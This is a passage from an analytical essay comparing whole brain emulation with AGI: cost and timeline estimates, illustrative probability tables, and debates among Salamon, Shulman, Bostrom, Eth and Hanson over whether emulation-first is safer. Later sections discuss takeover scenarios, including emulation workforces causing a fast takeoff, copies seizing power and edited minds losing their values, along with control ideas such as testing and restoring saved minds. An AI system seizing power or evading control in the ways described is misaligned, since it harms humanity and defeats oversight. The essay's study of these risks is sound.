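Schons has become more optimistic about emulation. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse's connectome would take up to 17 years and that checking the computer's tracing of neurons would cost $7–21 billion. Schons found brain emulation absurd at the time. He now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million, because of three advances. Technicians can swell tissue enough to trace neurons with ordinary light microscopes, protein labels can give each neuron its own colour, and a Google program called PATHFINDER cuts human checking about 80-fold. However, an undated article from MIT's McGovern Institute puts the mouse map another 10 to 15 years away.

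Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, he thinks a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and allows that the human emulation could cost ten times as much and arrive 20 to 50 years later. That delay would move it to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s, so Sandberg's median of 2064 is still within Schons's overall range.

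His estimate is for a generic brain and assumes that costs keep falling. He extrapolates that, at current equipment prices, the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion.

Schons doubts that AI will shorten this timetable much. Emulation depends on dozens of steps that researchers must do in sequence, so if AI speeds up only a few, the others will still take as long. Many involve living or preserved tissue, can go no faster than the chemistry allows, and take years of practice to do well. Researchers might also discover that they have to measure hundreds of kinds of molecule to predict what a neuron will do. PATHFINDER is partial evidence against him, since AI has already removed much of what was the largest expense in mapping a mouse brain. But that saving came from image analysis, the kind of step where he expects AI to help most.

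More funding could also bring emulation sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts its annual funding in the low tens of millions of dollars. According to the post, emulation would probably arrive considerably sooner if it received the hundreds of billions that now go to AI, but such spending is unlikely before AGI.

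### How soon could AGI build an emulation?

The same post also estimates how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. It assumes that a superintelligent AI would quickly do all the analysis, which leaves physical work:

- Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change would take 3–12 months, because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
- Scanning a mouse, emulating it and comparing its behaviour with a real mouse's would take 2–4 months.
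- Preparing, imaging and reconstructing a human brain would take another 2–4 months, with tens of thousands of microscopes working in parallel.

The steps mostly have to be done in sequence. The post's very optimistic estimate for the total is about six months, if nearly everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment. Its more realistic estimate is over a year, and its opening summary suggests several years.

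The mouse test seems especially likely to take longer. A few months would be enough to find out whether an emulated mouse can walk and learn a maze, but not whether its memory and temperament stay normal for years. A cautious team might repeat the work with monkeys before destroying a human brain. If AGI were only about as capable as human researchers, the work would still face many of the delays that Schons describes. But if AGI arrived in the 2030s, it would bring emulation forward by decades even if emulation took another five years.

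### What are the chances that emulation comes first?

The following figures are invented, to show how dates for the two technologies combine into a probability. "After 2060" includes never.

| Period | AGI arrives | Emulation arrives | Emulation comes first, by AGI's arrival period |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2035 | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2036–45 | 20% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 2046–60 | 12% | 30% | 3.0% |
| After 2060 | 8% | 60% | 5.6% |
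| Total | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |

The last column follows if the two dates are independent and each technology is equally likely to come first when both arrive in the same period. For example, AGI has a 12% chance of arriving in 2046–60. If it does, emulation has a 10% chance of having arrived earlier and a 30% chance of arriving in the same period, so the entry is 12% × (10% + 15%) = 3%. The column adds up to a 10% chance that emulation comes first. Of those 10 percentage points, 8.6 come from cases where AGI arrives after 2045, so emulation has a real chance only if AI progress slows down a great deal.

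Counting every tie as a win for AGI would lower emulation's chance to 4.6%, while counting every tie as a win for emulation would raise it to 15.4%. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance far lower, at 1.3%.

But the dates aren't independent. AGI would probably speed up emulation, as the post's timetable suggests. That help would come too late for emulation to arrive first, but it can mislead a forecaster. Someone might give emulation 9% in 2036–45 mainly because they expect AGI to build it. Treating the dates as independent would then wrongly count some of those cases as emulation arriving first. If half of emulation's probability in every period depended on help from an earlier AGI, its chance of coming first would fall from 10% to 5%. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by estimating when emulation would arrive without AGI.

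Brain research might also speed up AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that the effect is tiny at current spending, with another $100 million for emulation research bringing AGI forward by about a day. But in the example, emulation mostly comes first when AGI arrives after 2045, and by then neuroscientists would have had two more decades to discover principles that AI builders could use. Byrnes expects the knowledge needed for emulation to lead to brain-like AI within a couple of years.

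A halt to AI development would have the opposite effect. If governments kept AGI from arriving until after 2060 but let emulation research continue, the invented figures would give emulation a 70% chance of coming first (a 40% chance of arriving by 2060, plus half of the remaining 60%). If such a halt had a 10% chance of happening and the original figures ignored it, emulation's overall chance of coming first would rise from 10% to 16%. But the halt would have to last for decades and still allow researchers to use neuron-tracing AI and run a human mind on a very large computer.

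## Would it be safer if emulation came first?

Two researchers on AI risk, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, argued that humanity would probably be safer if emulation came before AGI. In a talk on their joint work, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon pointed out that machines could have a far wider range of goals than animals do. She thought most changes to the world on the scale a powerful AGI could make would kill everyone. An emulation would at least begin with the motives of the person it copied.

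People could also prepare for emulations, because they already know a lot about human psychology. Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, suggested using that knowledge to choose whom to scan and to design institutions in which emulations gain by behaving well. Operators could then test an emulation in ways nobody can test a person. They could run the same saved mind repeatedly in different situations, and restore the saved copy if it began to change. Salamon accepted that moral objections might prevent this.

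Salamon's other main argument was that emulations could give a leading project more time to work on safety. Developers in an arms race have a reason to skimp on safety, but a developer with a comfortable lead can be more careful. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before any other country. She calculated that if a project had a similar lead and emulations that ran a thousand times faster than people, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety.

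Salamon reported an informal poll from a workshop at the Singularity Summit 2009, a conference on the future of AI, in which the "vast majority" of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. She gave no numbers, and people who attend such workshops probably worry about AGI more than most experts do.

Salamon herself doubted that a world of emulations would be stable, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. Competition might also wear away human values, or the copies of a single person might seize power. She was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first, since better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would all speed up brain-like AI too. She concluded that the idea was at least worth investigating.

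### How much thinking time would a lead buy?

A project's thinking time is its lead multiplied by the speed of its emulations. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines emulations that run 100,000 times faster than people and use a six-month lead to think about AI safety for 50,000 years. But a 2026 LessWrong post, the source of the running costs given earlier, estimates that current connections between chips would limit an emulation to about five times human speed. The table multiplies each speed by Bostrom's lead, Salamon's, and the roughly one-year lead that Hanson thought was the most an emulation project could expect.

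| Lead | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.5 years | 500 years | 50,000 years |
| One year | 5 years | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
| Four years | 20 years | 4,000 years | 400,000 years |

The fivefold limit comes from having to keep thousands of chips synchronized. Each step simulates a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, and every chip must finish it before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step can take 20 microseconds. A chip needs about 11 of those to update its share of the brain, about 4.3 million neurons, which leaves 9 for everything else. At ten times human speed, each step could take only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the updates. At Salamon's thousandfold speed, each step could take only a tenth of a microsecond, but a single message between chips and its reply take about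 one microsecond.

The post's estimate of $40,000 an hour to run 20,000 chips assumes fairly detailed neurons, each with five electrical compartments, and software that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. The number of chips depends mainly on the memory needed to store the state of about 170 trillion synapses. The estimate also assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has shown. The cost doubles to $80,000 an hour if they can't, and falls to $20,000 if they can delete even more.

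With 1% of the world's AI chips, a leader could run 20 emulations at five times human speed. Over a four-year lead, they would do 400 years of thinking, at a cost of about $28 billion. Human experts at $200 an hour would provide the same number of hours for about $700 million. The emulations' only advantage would be that each could follow one line of thought for 20 subjective years.

Salamon had also hoped that fast emulations would provide more thinking per unit of computing power, so that researchers would rely on theory instead of brute force. With these hardware requirements, emulations would provide less than AI models do, since the chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

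Better chips or simpler models of neurons could change this a great deal. The post cites Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's cognitive work, which is hundreds of times lower than the post's own figure for an emulation. But Salamon's argument requires years of reliable work, and a simplified copy might imitate someone well for a few seconds yet fail to develop as that person would over several years.

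### Would people understand and trust an emulation?

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts each of the claims that emulations would be better understood than AI, would have human values, and would lead to a slower takeoff (the transition from roughly human-level intelligence to far greater capability).

He agreed that people have long experience of what human minds can and can't do. But that experience doesn't show how a copied mind would respond to changes meant to make it smarter, and careful programmers might design an AI to be more predictable. This objection is weaker for today's large models, which developers train instead of designing piece by piece. The LessWrong post argues that researchers can still see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have tested it much more. But researchers could also record every neuron in an emulation,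 so the AI's advantage is mostly that they have had more practice with it.

Bostrom thought that copying someone's motives might require a very accurate emulation. Even a perfect copy could be selfish or cruel, and it's hard to predict how a virtuous person would behave if they became superhumanly intelligent and had a chance to rule the world. Eth was more hopeful, because brains tolerate small errors and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies.

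The evidence on brain damage and drugs supports Eth only in part. Patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the brain's fast responses seem robust. Learning and mood are more delicate. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how they think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for plasticity might therefore pass a psychiatric interview but turn into a rather different person over the following months. Only a long test would reveal this, and it would use up the lead, since observing ten years of an emulation's life at five times human speed would take two years.

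Language models have also weakened one argument for emulation, Eth's worry that nobody could specify human values to a machine. According to the LessWrong post, these models have already learned a lot about human values from human writing. But Bostrom expected a superintelligence to understand human intentions easily, and thought the difficulty was getting it to care about them. An emulation of a kind person might still be more likely to care about them.

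### Could emulations cause a fast takeoff?

Bostrom saw some reasons to expect a slower takeoff from emulation. Emulations use computers inefficiently, so they would have less spare hardware to expand onto. They might also surpass people only in speed and numbers, while an AI could combine all the available computing power into one mind. He didn't find these reasons conclusive, and he doubted that slower would be better overall, because a slow takeoff is more likely to produce several competing powers. In *Superintelligence 27* (2015), her notes on the chapter, Grace suggested that emulation might even lead to the faster transition, since progress towards it could be unusually abrupt.

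Shulman, in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), had already described how emulations might cause a fast takeoff. Once a project can run an emulated engineer for less than a human engineer's wage, it can expand its research staff simply by adding computers. Shulman defined knowledge, s, as the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations. Hardware, h, is the project's stock of computers, and efficiency, e, is how many emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

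ds/dt = h × e(s)

In the simplest case, efficiency is proportional to knowledge (e = ks), and knowledge doubles every ln 2/(hk) years. If a project's knowledge doubles every year, ten times as much hardware would make it double about every five weeks. If efficiency rises more slowly than knowledge, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress may soon become very slow. If efficiency rises faster than knowledge, each doubling takes less time than the last.

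Shulman thought a government could give such a project enough of its country's server farms to run millions of copies. A private firm could raise money by secretly selling games and music that its emulations had made.

The high running costs don't refute this argument, because it applies only once those costs have fallen to the level of wages. At a wage of $200 an hour and a price of $2 per chip-hour, an emulation could use 100 chips. The world's 40 million chips could then run 400,000 emulations. That is fewer than the millions Shulman describes, but at least 800 times the number of people who now work directly on emulation.

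Hanson replied that the easy improvements would soon run out, and that leaks would keep any lead small. He also thought Shulman had miscounted the cost of an em's labour. A firm that uses an em for its own research gives up the wages it could have earned by renting it out, so the labour isn't especially cheap. Shulman answered that renting out ems would put the secret design at risk, and that as long as only one firm knew the design, its spending would buy much more research than anyone else's. The economist James Miller objected that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman thought lenders would provide the money only if they trusted that contracts would hold and that no government would seize the technology.

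Hanson's reply is persuasive about firms in ordinary markets. But a government seeking military power might not care about lost wages, and Miller worried that the United States and China would each take large risks to win a race for emulation.

They also disagreed about whether copies would cooperate. Shulman proposed scanning loyal people, testing their copies exhaustively and regularly restoring them from saved versions. Hanson doubted that early ems would be so united, since even twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman later argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could be very dangerous to outsiders even if its motives were entirely human.

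### Would smarter emulations keep their values?

An emulation that stayed exactly as clever as the original person would eventually fall behind AI, so its owners would want to improve it. They could make random changes to many copies, keep whichever did best on a test, and repeat. This requires little understanding of the brain, but selecting for test scores does nothing to preserve kindness or honesty. Salamon warned that edited brains could become inhuman quickly.

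Bostrom worried that ethical restrictions on experimenting with digital people would hold back research into their motives, so emulations might become dangerously intelligent before anyone had checked their goals. But relaxing the restrictions could cause great suffering. He suggested improving a few emulations first, having unimproved ones study them, and improving the rest only if the reviewers found no harm. Eth expected emulations to be careful about changing themselves anyway, because they wouldn't want to become the kind of agent they now disapprove of.

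Bostrom's safeguard would work best for small improvements, because the reviewers have to recognise bad motives in minds cleverer than their own. It also takes time, so a project under pressure from rivals might skip it.

### Two transitions instead of one

If AGI comes first, humanity faces one dangerous transition. If emulation comes first, it has to survive the arrival of emulations and then a second transition, when somebody builds AGI anyway. Bostrom expected this because mature AI would be the more powerful technology. Emulation-first is therefore safer only if

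r₁ + (1 − r₁) × r₂ < r

where r₁ is the risk from the arrival of emulations, r₂ is the risk from AGI in a world that has survived it, and r is the risk from AGI if it comes first.

Suppose the arrival of emulations carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. If AGI-first carries a 50% risk, emulation-first is safer as long as it reduces the later risk from AGI to below about 47%. If AGI-first carries a 10% risk, emulation-first has to cut the later risk almost in half, to below about 5.3%. If AGI-first carries a risk of 5% or less, emulation-first can't be safer. This is why Bostrom thought that emulation-first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AGI.

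He did expect emulations to make the second transition safer. They would be closer to AGI in speed and numbers than biological people are, which might make AGI easier to control, and the leading project could use its head start to work on safety. But he couldn't tell whether these benefits would outweigh the added risk.

Eth thought it would be safer if emulation came first, because he considered the first transition, to emulation, fairly safe. There were already seven billion human-level minds, and none had taken over the world. He also argued that the brain's messy structure would slow an emulation trying to improve itself, so people would have time to stop a dangerous one. This doesn't fully address Shulman's scenario, in which takeoff begins with a large, coordinated workforce of emulations rather than a single one that goes wrong.

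Eth also hoped that society would choose unusually ethical people to upload. He conceded that this might not happen in Hanson's em economy, where employers would select ems for profit and fierce competition could lead firms to neglect safety. That economy might still produce patient, careful workers who make fewer mistakes.

Bostrom argued that promoting emulation would be most attractive to someone who is very pessimistic about controlling AI but not too worried about neuromorphic AI, competing powers or a second transition. This person would also want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late, and would expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time if nobody intervenes. Almost no current forecast meets that last condition.

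### Should anyone try to change the order?

Even people who would prefer emulation first may have reason not to fund it. Bostrom argued that if emulation were going to come first anyway, speeding it up would only leave less time for safety work. If it weren't, the funding might produce neuromorphic AI instead. He thought this would probably be the most dangerous kind of AI, because its builders could copy parts of the brain without understanding them, and the result wouldn't have human motives by default.

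Eth accepted this and looked for a technology that would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. He described safety as a J-shaped curve, in which AI first gets messier and harder to align as it becomes more like a brain, and becomes safer again only when it is close enough to a real brain to share human values. He proposed nanoscale neural probes, which would record activity inside the synapses of a living brain. He thought emulation would probably be impossible without them, while neuromorphic AI might need only general principles that researchers could find in other ways.

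The probes would also give neuromorphic AI some advantage over de novo AGI. Eth thought they could still reduce the chance of neuromorphic AI arriving first, because he expected it to arrive close in time to emulation and further in time from de novo AGI. A few years' help is more likely to change which technology comes first when the two would arrive close together. But if de novo AGI is decades ahead of emulation, as most forecasts now imply, the probes are unlikely to make emulation come first.

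The Effective Altruism Forum post that calls emulation research net harmful gives another reason to doubt Eth's plan. It agrees that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but expects most projects to solve only some of the problems. AI developers could use those partial results long before anyone had an emulation with human values. The post mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

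On this view, the most dangerous discoveries would be the rules by which neurons learn. An emulation without them would be safer, but it couldn't learn and so would be little more useful than a language model. Filling the gaps with machine learning would add capabilities that didn't come from a human brain, which would weaken the reason for trusting the emulation. The post is more open to mapping connections, which may not reveal how neurons learn. Eth's probes would record living synapses at work, so they might reveal the learning rules that the post warns about.

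Current research is probably too small to do much harm, if the LessWrong post is right that another $100 million would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The post assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Its estimates range from about five hours to four days, but these are averages, so they don't rule out the rare but important discovery that the forum post warns about. A programme large enough to bring emulation before AGI would also have to work out far more about the brain than $100 million could pay for.

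The expected benefit is just as small. The LessWrong post estimates that if emulation comes after AGI, an extra $100 million now would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, because AGI could quickly redo most of the earlier work. This speedup would matter mainly if governments halted further AI development and emulations were useful during the halt. Even then, the money would make little difference if the halt was certain to last, because researchers would have time to finish without it, or if the halt collapsed before they were ready.

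For a halt that might end at any time, the post compares the chance of finishing emulation before it ends with and without the extra 0.3 months. If emulation takes a year to build, the $100 million raises that chance by at most 0.9 percentage points, and the post uses 0.3 points as a more realistic figure. It then assumes a 1% chance that such a halt happens and that emulations would be useful, and that having them in time would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a risk reduction of about three in a million. If the chance of a useful halt were 10%, the reduction would be about three in 100,000.
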